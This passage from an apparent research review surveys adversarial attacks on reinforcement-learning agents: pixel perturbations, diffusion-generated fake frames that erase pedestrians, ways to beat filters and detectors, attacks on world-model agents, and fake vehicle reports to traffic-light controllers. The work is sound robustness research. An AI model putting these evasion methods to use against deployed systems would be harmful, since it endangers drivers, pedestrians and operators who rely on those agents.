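and raises λ until the alarm stays silent. This costs the attacker some damage, because fewer perturbations remain available, but the detector prevents the attack only if none of those is harmful. Everett and colleagues note that defences of image classifiers, including detectors, often fail against more sophisticated attacks.

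The agent also needs a way to choose its action after an alarm. A photo-sorting program can set a suspicious image aside, but a car has to keep steering. A detector with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent per step would interrupt a 1,000-step episode about ten times without any attack. It may also raise an alarm when something rare but real happens, which is when the agent most needs the observation.

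### Cleaning observations

A filter is meant to recover the original observation instead. *Principal component analysis* (PCA) keeps only the directions in which normal observations vary most. Suppose two inputs are always equal in normal play, and the policy's score for "brake" is 3x₁ − x₂. An attacker who can change each input by 0.1 lowers this score by 0.4 by subtracting 0.1 from x₁ and adding 0.1 to x₂. Because this change makes the inputs unequal, PCA removes it completely. An attacker who knows about PCA subtracts 0.1 from both inputs instead, which passes through the filter unchanged and lowers the score by 0.2. The filter has halved the damage, and it can't reduce it further without also removing real information.

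An *autoencoder* is a network trained to reproduce normal observations, usually through a narrow middle layer that is too small to encode unusual detail. A diffusion model learns to remove noise in many small steps. When used as a defence, it first adds noise to the observation to mask the perturbation, then reconstructs a clean version. An attacker who knows the filter can compute gradients through it and average them over several draws of the noise, although this takes far more computation with a diffusion model. The attacker can also choose a false observation that looks normal, so the filter has nothing to remove. Even without an attacker, a filter trained on ordinary traffic might erase a real obstacle it has rarely seen.

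### Combining defences

Mohan and colleagues combined three filters for a simulated car controlled by a DQN. One adds random noise, one is an autoencoder and one uses PCA. The policy receives the average of their outputs. The table shows results over 100 episodes on a highway and 100 at a merge. The collision rate is the share of episodes with a crash.

| Condition | Highway: reward | Highway: collision rate | Merge: reward | Merge: collision rate |
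|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 30.63 | 0.03 | 11.93 | 0.01 |
| FGSM, no defence | 5.87 | 0.50 | 2.90 | 0.69 |
| FGSM, random noise | 6.57 | 0.25 | 7.85 | 0.39 |
| FGSM, autoencoder | 6.94 | 0.24 | 7.83 | 0.39 |
| FGSM, PCA | 7.15 | 0.26 | 8.07 | 0.39 |
| FGSM, all three | 18.38 | 0.09 | 11.49 | 0.02 |

The combination did far better than any single filter, but it is unclear why. Mohan and colleagues suggest that each filter compensates for the others' failures. However, the random noise doesn't remove the perturbation, so about a third of it always reaches the policy. The autoencoder's middle layer is also wider than its input (64 numbers versus 25), so it could learn to copy the input, perturbation included.

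The attack in these tests was the easiest to defend against, because Mohan and colleagues computed FGSM on the policy alone, as if the attacker did not know about the filters. An attacker who knew about them could compute the gradient through the average of all three with little more work.

Several policies can also vote on each action. If a perturbation fools each of three policies 30 per cent of the time, independently, it fools at least two of them 22 per cent of the time, so voting helps only a little. Huang and colleagues found that policies for the same game tend to fail on the same perturbations, which reduces the benefit further. An attacker who knows all three policies can add up their losses and search for one perturbation that fools any two.

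## Do defences survive attacks they were not built for, and what do they cost?

Most published tests use the kind of attack the defended policy was trained to resist, which makes small changes to each input number. The policy can still fail when the input changes in another way. Some defences also lower the return when there is no attack, although one line of theoretical work suggests this is avoidable.

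### Brightness, blur and rotation

Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, altered Atari screens in ways that do not depend on the policy, so the attacker needs neither its weights nor its gradients. One change adjusts brightness and contrast by replacing each pixel value s with αs + β. The others blur the screen, rotate it, shift it by a pixel or two, tilt its perspective or add compression artefacts.

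The first tests used ordinary DQN agents. In BankHeist, rotating the screen by 1.4 degrees cut the agent's score to 2 points, and shifting it by one pixel in each direction cut it to 13. The Carlini and Wagner attack, which needs the policy's action values, cut it to 15. Across five games and six kinds of change, 27 of the 30 altered versions were closer to the original than the Carlini and Wagner screens were, by a standard measure of visual similarity.

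Korkmaz calls the changes imperceptible, but some settings were drastic. In Riverraid, the brightness change multiplied each pixel value by 2.4 and subtracted 275. On a scale from 0 to 255, this turns every pixel darker than about 115 black.

The same settings were then used to test agents trained with the SA penalty or RADIAL, both of which aim to keep the chosen action the same under small changes to the input. In the table, 0 means no loss of score and 1 means the lowest possible score.

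| Change | BankHeist: plain | BankHeist: SA | BankHeist: RADIAL | Pong: plain | Pong: SA | Pong: RADIAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Compression | 0.98 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Perspective | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Blur | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Rotation | 1.00 | 0.99 or more | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
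| Shift | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Robust training gave almost no protection except against blur. But the performance of agents without robust training already collapsed in these settings, so the table can't show whether the robust agents were any worse.

Korkmaz bases that stronger claim on tests that varied the size of each change. In one test, adding anything from 3.1 to 20 to the pixel values made a robustly trained agent's performance collapse but barely affected a plain agent's. The robust agents had trained against changes of about one grey level, so this result doesn't contradict any guarantee, but it shows that an agent defended against one kind of change can be more vulnerable than a plain agent to another.

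### Where the sensitivity goes

An image can be written as a sum of wave patterns. High-frequency patterns alternate from one pixel to the next, like a fine chequerboard, and low-frequency patterns vary slowly across the screen. A uniform change in brightness has a frequency of zero.

Korkmaz (2021), in *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies*, searched for the smallest perturbation that changed an agent's action in RoadRunner, BankHeist and Freeway. For agents trained with the SA penalty, the perturbations were concentrated at lower frequencies than for agents trained without it. Korkmaz concludes that robust agents may be more sensitive to low-frequency changes, which would explain the later result with brightness.

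A shift of the most harmful pattern to a lower frequency doesn't by itself show that robust training made the policy more sensitive to that pattern. Suppose a policy's score for "up" is 3x₁ − x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are neighbouring pixels. If each pixel can change by at most ε, the worst change raises x₁ and lowers x₂, which moves the score by 4ε. Raising both, which is a lower-frequency change, moves it by 2ε. If robust training changes the score to x₁ + x₂, raising both becomes the worst change, but it still moves the score by 2ε. The brightness test is better evidence because it compares the two agents' actual losses.

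Korkmaz also mapped which pixels mattered by turning them black one at a time and measuring how much action value the agent lost. In RoadRunner, the plain agent was most sensitive to several rows in an area the player can't enter, while the robust agent was sensitive to a column elsewhere. In BankHeist, both agents had a similar sensitive patch around the fuel gauge. Korkmaz concludes that robust training removes some non-robust features and creates others. The RoadRunner maps fit that conclusion, but the fuel gauge in BankHeist is information the player needs, since a player who runs out of fuel loses a life.

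The same paper reports that the Carlini and Wagner attack changed the SA agents' actions while staying within their certified perturbation budget. A valid proof for a screen guarantees that no perturbation within that budget changes the agent's action, so the training cannot have produced a valid proof for every screen.

### Fake frames that look real

An attacker can also replace the whole frame with a plausible picture of a different situation. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, call their version of this attack SHIFT. It uses a diffusion model, which here generates pictures from pure noise instead of cleaning observations:

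1. Before the attack, the model learns from normal play to generate the next frame from the last four frames and actions. Each environment needs its own model, but the model works against any policy for that environment.
2. During the attack, the model generates a frame that fits a given history.
3. At each step of the generation, the attacker adjusts the picture to lower Q(s, π(s̃)). This is the value, in the true state s, of the action the policy would choose on the fake frame s̃.
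4. A further adjustment keeps the picture realistic. It lowers the error that an autoencoder, trained on normal frames, makes when it reproduces the picture.

The attacker needs the true state, the policy and its action values. The attack has two versions, SHIFT-O and SHIFT-I. SHIFT-O generates each frame from the true history. In a driving simulator, it removed the pedestrians from a crossing and left the rest of the scene almost unchanged. SHIFT-I generates each frame from the fake history it has already shown, so the agent follows an imaginary episode. In the same scene, it showed the car already past the crossing.

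Sun and colleagues tested both versions against five defences. SA-DQN, WocaR-DQN and CAR-DQN rely on robust training, while DMBP and DP-DQN use diffusion models to recover the true observation. The table gives average scores when SHIFT attacks every step. Without an attack, a plain DQN scores 21 in Pong, 34.1 in the road-crossing game Freeway and 40.3 in the driving simulator AirSim.

| Agent | Pong: O | Pong: I | Freeway: O | Freeway: I | AirSim: O | AirSim: I |
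|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DQN | −21.0 | −21.0 | 1.2 | 12.2 | 9.8 | 6.2 |
| SA-DQN | −21.0 | −20.8 | 19.4 | 19.4 | 5.4 | 3.7 |
| WocaR-DQN | −21.0 | −21.0 | 20.2 | 20.2 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| CAR-DQN | −20.8 | −21.0 | 10.2 | 15.0 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| DP-DQN | −20.6 | −21.0 | 21.8 | 10.6 | 18.8 | 4.8 |
| DMBP | −14.0 | −20.6 | 22.0 | 19.2 | 20.8 | 6.2 |

The paper claims reward reductions of more than 50 per cent, which is true of most results but not all. In Freeway, SHIFT-O lowered the scores of four of the five defended agents by only 35 to 43 per cent. In the shooting game Doom, SHIFT-O attacks on a quarter of the steps left four of the five with 61 to 65 points, compared with 75.4 for an unattacked DQN.

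These percentages are measured against a plain DQN, so they also include any points a defence loses without an attack. In Freeway, DP-DQN scored about 30 under the weakest PGD attack. Compared with that score, DP-DQN scored about 27 per cent lower under SHIFT-O and about 65 per cent lower under SHIFT-I.

Older attacks lowered DP-DQN's score much less than SHIFT-O did. In Freeway, it still scored 29 points under PGD and PA-AD, even when they could change each pixel by 15 grey levels, and 27.2 when the screen was rotated by one degree. Yet the rotation changed more of DP-DQN's actions than SHIFT-O did, 27 per cent against 23 per cent.

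SHIFT's frames also had the lowest reconstruction errors, which Sun and colleagues use as a measure of realism. But SHIFT is designed to lower this error, using the same kind of autoencoder detector, so the comparison favours it. The faintest PGD attack did slightly better than either version of SHIFT on another measure, how much consecutive frames differ.

### Is a changed scene a fair test?

If an attacker replaces a car's camera feed with a convincing image of an empty crossing, even a perfect driver with no other information would drive on. A resulting crash shows that the car depends on a feed an attacker can replace, but it doesn't show that the policy is brittle. Rotating the image is a better test of brittleness, because the correct move in Pong stays the same when the whole picture tilts by a degree.

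The objection is weaker against agents with a memory. Under SHIFT-O, a pedestrian can vanish between one frame and the next, which would make a careful driver slow down. Sun and colleagues accept that a good enough detector could notice the disappearance. SHIFT-I avoids such jumps, but a single true observation would expose it. They describe a trade-off in which existing attacks can change the meaning of a scene, fit the agent's recent observations or stay close to the true scene, but none does all three well.

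It is also unclear how much of the damage comes from a real change of meaning. Under the paper's definition, a frame has changed its meaning if the nearest possible game screen is not the true one. That includes a frame in which one car has moved by a pixel, which rarely justifies a different action. To find out, researchers could give the same fake frames to a person or a near-perfect policy. Any points they also lose would be caused by the false information, and only the remaining loss would show a weakness in the policy.

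### Why robust training can end in a worse policy

Robust training often lowers the return without an attack. Li, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, studied this with PPO. Ordinary training maximises V(π), the expected return of policy π. Robust training maximises the return under the strongest attacker ν:

max over π of min over ν of V(π∘ν)

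Here π∘ν is the policy acting on the observations that ν produces. If no permitted attack changes the best action in any state, both problems have the same best policy, but neither kind of training is guaranteed to find it. Li and colleagues prove, under smoothness and other assumptions, that robust training approaches a point where the gradient is zero. Small adjustments no longer help there, although a much better policy may exist elsewhere.

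Training against the strongest attacker makes it easier for a policy to get stuck at a poor setting. Suppose a policy has one adjustable weight, and the settings 1, 2 and 3 earn 1, 2 and 3 points without an attack. An attacker can take away 2 points at setting 2 and nothing at the others, so under attack the settings earn 1, 0 and 3 points. Setting 3 is best in both cases. Ordinary training climbs from 1 to 3, but robust training that starts at 1 stays there because moving to 2 would lower the score.

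Li and colleagues found this pattern in a problem with two states and two actions, where about a third of the starting policies ended at a poor solution. On four robot tasks, training against the strongest attacker lowered the return in attack-free runs by 32 to 72 per cent. These experiments fit the explanation, but the evidence for the mechanism in large networks is indirect because nobody can map the full set of policies for such a network.

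Their remedy, BARPO, trains against a weaker attacker. This attacker chooses the observation that most changes the policy's action probabilities, measured by KL divergence, instead of the one that most lowers the return. The SA penalty uses the same search but adds the change in probabilities to the loss, whereas BARPO maximises the return under the attack. The full method, BAR-PPO, also includes the ordinary training objective. The table shows returns without an attack and under the worst of six attacks, using the median of 17 trained agents per method.

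| Task | PPO: no attack | PPO: worst | Strongest attacker: no attack | Strongest attacker: worst | BAR-PPO: no attack | BAR-PPO: worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 | 79 | 2,101 | 1,001 | 3,684 | 1,340 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 | 336 | 2,095 | 1,270 | 4,732 | 2,699 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 | −213 | 1,412 | 1,079 | 4,837 | 3,181 |
| Ant | 5,381 | −3,107 | 1,709 | 1,648 | 5,024 | 2,825 |

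BAR-PPO's return without an attack was nearly as high as PPO's. Its return under the worst attack was higher than those of the SA penalty, RADIAL and WocaR on all four tasks, but still 34 to 64 per cent lower than its return without an attack.

Some of the trade-off between return with and without an attack also remains. Without the ordinary objective, BARPO earned about 3,600 on HalfCheetah with no attack and 3,330 under the worst attack, judging from the percentage gains in the paper. Adding the ordinary objective raised the return with no attack to 4,837 but lowered the return under the worst attack to 3,181. PPO is also a modest baseline, since plain SAC earned nearly twice as much on HalfCheetah in tests by Nakanishi and colleagues. A robust policy that matches PPO may therefore still be far from the best possible return.

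### The assumption behind a shared optimum

Li and colleagues claim in their work on infinity measurement error that robustness need not reduce performance, but this depends on the assumption that no permitted observation changes the best action. The assumption fails in the three-room example of Zhang and colleagues and when pedestrians are removed from a frame.

Li and colleagues argue that exceptions are rare because they estimate that the volume of exceptional states shrinks in proportion to ε^d, where d is the number of inputs. With ε = 0.15 and 17 inputs, ε^d is about 10⁻¹⁴. This estimate would be right if actions tied only at isolated points, but the states where two actions tie normally form a surface, like a border on a map, and the volume within ε of a surface shrinks only in proportion to ε.

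Suppose 17 independent readings each follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and "left" is the best action when their sum is positive. An attacker who can change each reading by up to 0.15 can move the sum by up to 2.55. Since the sum has a standard deviation of about 4.1, that is enough to reverse the best action in about 46 per cent of states.

The rule in this example is unusually simple, and many of the reversals would do little harm because the two actions are nearly tied. The assumption is more plausible in Atari games with tiny attack budgets. Li and colleagues trained CAR-DQN on four games with five random seeds each, and its scores with and without a PGD attack were almost the same throughout training. This supports the idea that the same policy can be optimal with and without such attacks, but SHIFT's results for CAR-DQN show that it is little evidence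 of robustness to other attacks.

### How tests overstate robustness

A defence looks better than it is when it is tested only against weak attacks. In tests by Li and colleagues, a Walker2d policy trained with the SA penalty scored 4,875 without an attack and 4,833 under MAD, a loss of less than 1 per cent. The stronger PA-AD attack cut its score to 997.

*Hidden gradients* can weaken even a strong attack. Suppose a defence rounds every input to one of 16 levels. A tiny change usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and FGSM leaves the input unchanged. An attacker who ignores the rounding when computing the gradient, or who tries many changes, may still succeed. Very large action values have a similar effect. If the best action's value is at least 200 higher than the others, the softmax gives the other actions probabilities so small that they round to zero in 32-bit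 arithmetic, and the gradient vanishes. Dividing every action value by 100 would restore the gradient without changing any decision.

A study with too few training runs can miss fragile policies. If one run in five produces a fragile policy, the chance of seeing none is 51 per cent with three runs and 2 per cent with 17. Li and colleagues report the median, which is less sensitive to lucky runs but also doesn't reveal fragile policies when only a fifth of runs produce them. Variation between episodes also makes defences hard to compare. Under SHIFT-I attacks on a quarter of the steps in Doom, SA-DQN averaged −30.8 over ten runs with a standard deviation of 206, and CAR-DQN averaged −19.6 with a standard deviation of 190, so these results can't establish which defence is better.

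### A common benchmark

Standard software could remove some of these differences between papers. In *RoAd-RL*, Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) present a library that lets researchers combine any policy, attack, defence and measure of robustness. They used it to test DQN, PPO and SAC agents on two tasks, landing a spacecraft (LunarLander) and driving on a highway. The attacks were FGSM, PGD and JSMA, which changes only the most influential inputs. They tested 192 combinations in total, including several filters and detectors and cases without an attack or a defence.

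The score is the area under a graph of return against attack budget ε, from 0 to 0.05, divided by the area for an unattacked agent. A score of 1 means no loss of return. The table shows some of the results. The moving average covers the last three observations, and rounding leaves 16 levels per input.

| Agent and attack | No defence | Moving average | Rounding | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander DQN, FGSM | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.55 | −2.02 |
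| LunarLander DQN, PGD | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.43 | −2.02 |
| LunarLander SAC, PGD | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.35 | −0.63 |
| Highway DQN, FGSM | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Highway SAC, PGD | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.98 | 0.17 |

The defences often did more harm than the attacks. The detector replaces a suspicious observation with an older one, so each false alarm makes the agent act on outdated information. The moving average helped the SAC agent in LunarLander but roughly halved the score of the SAC agent on the highway, which the attacks had barely affected. The highway result contradicts the claim in the paper's summary that smoothing consistently performs well.

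The benchmark also has several of the faults it is meant to correct:

- **Weak attacks.** FGSM did more damage than PGD to the LunarLander DQN. PGD took ten steps of ε/10, so it reaches the edge of the budget only if every step goes the same way. If two of the ten go backwards, it ends at 0.6ε, while FGSM always moves the full ε.
- **Attacks that ignore the defence.** The library computes each attack on the policy and applies the defence afterwards. An attacker who knew about the moving average could add the same change to three observations in a row, and it would pass through intact.
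- **Unequal budgets.** The limit for DQN and PPO applies to each input separately, but for SAC it applies to the L2 norm of the whole change. With the highway task's 25 inputs, an attacker who spreads the change evenly can move each input by ε against DQN but only by ε/5 against SAC. This may be why the highway SAC agent looked so robust.
- **Few trained agents.** Mohan and colleagues ran 115,200 test episodes, but with only one trained agent for each algorithm and task. The three random seeds varied the test episodes and not the training.

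The PPO agents show why a robustness score should be reported with the ordinary return. In LunarLander, undefended PPO scored as high as 1.47 under attack, because the agent was so poor that disturbing it sometimes helped. On the highway, PPO scored exactly 1.000 under every attack and defence, as would a policy that takes the same action whatever it observes.

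## Do these weaknesses carry over to other kinds of agents and to systems in use?

Most experiments so far have tested attacks on policies that turn recent observations directly into an action, in games or simulated robots. Some newer agents also learn a model of how their environment works, and designers now apply reinforcement learning to traffic lights, cars and language models. Attacks work against several of these systems too, but almost all the tests are still simulations.

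### Agents that learn a model of the world

A *world model* is a network that predicts what will happen next. Dreamer, the family of agents that includes Dreamer V3, uses one as follows:

1. An encoder compresses the camera image into a short list of numbers.
2. The model combines these numbers with its memory of earlier steps to update the *latent state*, its internal summary of the situation.
3. A policy network, the *actor*, chooses an action from the latent state. A second network, the *critic*, estimates the return from it.

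After training on the model's predictions, the actor picks each action without planning ahead. An altered image could do lasting harm because the error enters the memory, but the memory could also help because it limits how far one false image can change the latent state.

*ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) attacked four versions of Dreamer on 20 simulated tasks, ten with robot arms and ten from the DeepMind Control Suite. The attacker had the agent's weights and used FGSM and ten-step PGD with five aims. The table shows the results for R2-Dreamer, the most robust version. Scores are averages over a range of attack budgets, and 1 is a perfect score. The last column counts how often each aim did the most damage across all 80 pairs of agent and task.

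| Aim of the attack | Robot arm | Control Suite | Most damaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random noise) | 0.87 | 0.82 | – |
| Change the action probabilities | 0.59 | 0.35 | 12 |
| Make the actions more random | 0.47 | 0.38 | 28 |
| Lower the critic's estimate | 0.50 | 0.35 | 32 |
| Move the latent state | 0.60 | 0.39 | 4 |
| Make the image contradict the model's prediction | 0.65 | 0.42 | 4 |

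Without an attack, R2-Dreamer scored 0.98 and 0.93, so attacks with every aim did serious damage. Zhang and colleagues conclude that corrupted value estimates can disrupt behaviour as much as a direct attack on the policy. But the critic doesn't choose actions after training, so an image that lowers its estimate does harm only by changing the latent state, which the actor also uses. We can therefore tell from the counts which aim leads an attacker to a harmful image, but not which part of the agent is weakest.

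The search method may also have affected the ranking. Two of the aims, changing the action probabilities and moving the latent state, are scored by distance from the unaltered result. A search that starts at the unaltered image therefore has little or no gradient to follow, which is also a problem with the SA penalty.

The next table shows whether errors build up in memory, using R2-Dreamer's scores on four Control Suite tasks when the attacker lowered the critic's estimate on only some frames. The losses are relative to an assumed score of 0.96 without an attack, which is what the agent earned under occasional random noise.

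| Frames attacked | Score | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| First half of the episode | 0.68 | 0.28 |
| Second half | 0.74 | 0.22 |
| Every second frame | 0.68 | 0.28 |
| Every fourth frame | 0.89 | 0.07 |
| Every sixth frame | 0.94 | 0.02 |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the greater harm from early attacks to errors that stay in the agent's memory. However, the losses from attacking each half separately add up to 0.50, almost the same as the loss from attacking every frame. If early errors had lasted, attacking only the first half would have reduced performance nearly as much as attacking throughout. The agent evidently recovers most of its performance once the images are clean. The small extra loss from early attacks could also have a physical cause, since a robot that has fallen over needs time to get up regardless of what it remembers. Testing an agent without a world model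 on the same tasks could separate these explanations, but the benchmark doesn't include such a test.

*WMAttack* (Guo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) automates the choice of attack. Its program starts from settings that worked on similar tasks, tests them on the agent and uses the results to propose better ones. The paper measures loss as the drop in return divided by the return without an attack. Against Dreamer V3, the program caused an average loss of 0.68 on 20 Control Suite tasks, compared with 0.35 for randomly chosen settings. On 26 Atari games, the averages were 1.03 and 0.45. A loss can exceed 1 because some games have negative scores. The loss on PrivateEye was 7.15, and without that game the program's Atari average is 0.79.

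The program could choose its own perturbation budget, and its objective didn't penalise large changes. In six of the Atari games it chose 22 to 26 grey levels per pixel, although the paper gives 20 as the upper limit. Some of its advantage over random settings may therefore come from larger changes. These budgets are also far above the quarter of a grey level that was enough to harm many early Atari policies.

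Guo and colleagues also attacked TD-MPC2, which, unlike DreamerV2, plans at every step by comparing sequences of actions in its learned model. TD-MPC2 lost 62% of its return on ten Control Suite tasks, while DreamerV2 lost 40% on ten. Planning didn't make TD-MPC2 safe, but the two agents differ in too many other ways to show that planning made the damage worse. More search helped KataGo against the ring attack, but KataGo always searches from the true board, whereas an agent that plans from an altered image may find a very good plan for the wrong situation.

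### Traffic lights that trust what cars report

A learned traffic-light controller decides which lanes get a green light and earns reward for reducing queues and waiting times. If it relies on cars to report their presence by radio, an attacker can report cars that don't exist.

In *Attacking Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control Systems with Colluding Vehicles*, Qu, Tang and Ma (2021) simulated 493 vehicles on Monaco's road network, which has 30 junctions with traffic lights. Thirty vehicles colluded to shorten their own journeys, and each could claim to be up to ten vehicles. They had no access to the lights' policies, so they used PPO to learn by trial and error when to make these false claims.

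| Colluders' reports | Colluders' average wait (seconds) | Other drivers' average wait (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 15.3 | 25.3 |
| Always ten vehicles | 2.0 | 37.6 |
| Learned strategy | 1.2 | 40.9 |

The learned strategy increased other drivers' waiting time by about 62 per cent, though the increase varied widely depending on which vehicles colluded. Colluders who always claimed to be ten vehicles, the maximum, saved 94 per cent as much time as those using the learned strategy. Qu and colleagues recommend updating the lights' policies frequently, because a real group might need at least a year to practise for 1,000 episodes. Frequent updates would do little against drivers who always claim the maximum, since they don't need to practise.

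*A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control* (Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman, 2026) studies an attacker with even less information. It simulates a real junction in Cologne with a controller trained by PPO. For each of eight lanes, the controller receives the length of the queue and the waiting time of the first car. The attacker controls the reports from one of the four roads and can only add fake cars to the reports for that road's two lanes. They can observe the traffic on that road and which lights are green, but don't have the controller's weights.

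The attacker trains a copy of the controller on these observations and uses PGD on the copy to choose how many cars to invent. The table compares this method with others by average waiting time in seconds.

| Attack | Up to 10 fake cars per lane | Up to 20 fake cars per lane |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Random number of fake cars | 9.8 | 16.2 |
| Copy trained on one road | 15.4 | 27.2 |
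| Copy trained on all four roads | 16.7 | 26.7 |
| Always the maximum | 17.5 | 28.4 |

With ten fake cars per lane and the one-road copy of the controller, an attacker raised the average wait on the other three roads from 3.2 to 14.8 seconds, while the wait on the attacker's own road fell from 2.2 to 1.7. In a separate test, also with ten fake cars per lane, even an attacker with the controller's real weights raised the average wait only to 17.0 seconds. Always claiming the maximum did at least as much damage as using the copy, and it requires no knowledge of the controller.

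The controller in the table was unusually vulnerable. The team trained five others in the same way, and their average waits under the ten-car attack ranged from 10.0 to 13.3 seconds. (The paper's list of limitations wrongly says that all results come from one controller.)

These attacks show that the controllers act on false reports, which is different from brittleness. A controller that gives more green time to a road with a longer reported queue is doing what its designers wanted. A hand-written program that responds to reported queues could make the same mistake, but neither study tested one. Saleh and colleagues did test a fixed timetable, which fake reports can't affect. Its average wait was 38.9 seconds, longer than the learned controller's wait with 20 fake cars per lane. The learned controller did worse than the timetable only when an attacker who had its weights could raise or lower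 every reading, which increased its average wait to 56.4 seconds.

Neither team tried its attack on real roads. Both used SUMO, a traffic simulator.

### A partly trained agent that resisted attack

More training doesn't always make a policy more robust. In *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control*, Dabholkar, Hare and colleagues (2023) trained agents to direct troops in a battle simulated in the video game StarCraft II. FGSM attacks sharply reduced the reward of a fully trained PPO agent but did much less harm to one whose training had ended early.

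The comparison covers one battle scenario, and the attacker had the agents' weights. The partly trained agent also earned much less reward before the attack, so its reward had less room to fall. Its actions rarely changed under attack, but a policy that hardly reacts to its input is not necessarily a good one. FGSM may also have been a weak test, because both this agent and a poorly trained A3C agent were often almost certain of their chosen action, which can make the gradient FGSM uses very small. Dabholkar and colleagues leave the cause to future work. In Go, by contrast, better-trained networks were harder to beat with simple tricks.

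### Language models trained by reinforcement learning

An altered input to a language model might be a reworded question or a math problem with an irrelevant sentence added. To find out whether reinforcement learning makes a model more sensitive to such changes, researchers would have to test it on both the original and the altered prompts, before and after that training.

Even then, the answer could depend on the measure. Suppose altering the prompts lowers a model's accuracy from 50 to 40 per cent before reinforcement learning, and from 80 to 66 per cent after it. The loss has grown from 10 to 14 percentage points, but it has shrunk from 20 to 17.5 per cent of the accuracy on unaltered prompts. Researchers would also need to compare the model with a second copy trained to imitate worked answers to the same problems. Otherwise, any difference might come from additional training in general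 and not from reinforcement learning.

It remains open whether reinforcement learning itself makes language models easier to distract. In support of the policy-cliff theory, Xu cites results showing that Qwen2.5-7B followed instructions less often after training than before. These results measure instruction-following rather than the effect of altering the prompts, which a test of robustness would measure. The figures alone also can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of more practice at mathematics.

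Many robots that follow written instructions learn by copying human demonstrations, so their failures under attack are evidence about reinforcement learning only if it was used to train the policy.

### Evidence from systems in use

The attacks on world-model agents, traffic lights and StarCraft agents all took place in simulation, as did Ahmed's tests of path-finding robots. Simulators let researchers repeat an attack thousands of times without hurting anyone, but they leave out much of what an attacker would face against a real system, such as other sensors, safety systems and human operators.

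*Security of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Demontis, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) reports that some vehicles already use reinforcement learning, and names Waymo and Tesla. It divides a self-driving car into perception, planning and control. If a learned policy does only the planning, it receives a processed description of the road from the perception software, such as the positions of other cars. An attacker who alters the camera image can then affect the policy only if the alteration also changes that description. Newer designs skip this step and turn raw sensor data straight into driving commands, so results from policies that act on images apply to them more directly.

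The one well-documented case of people deliberately exploiting a policy in public use is the ring attack that Kellin Pelrine and other players used against Go programs, where only games were at stake. The traffic studies document no comparable attack on a learned controller in use. Qu and colleagues mention real cyber-attacks on cities' camera systems and computer networks, but these did not target a learned policy.
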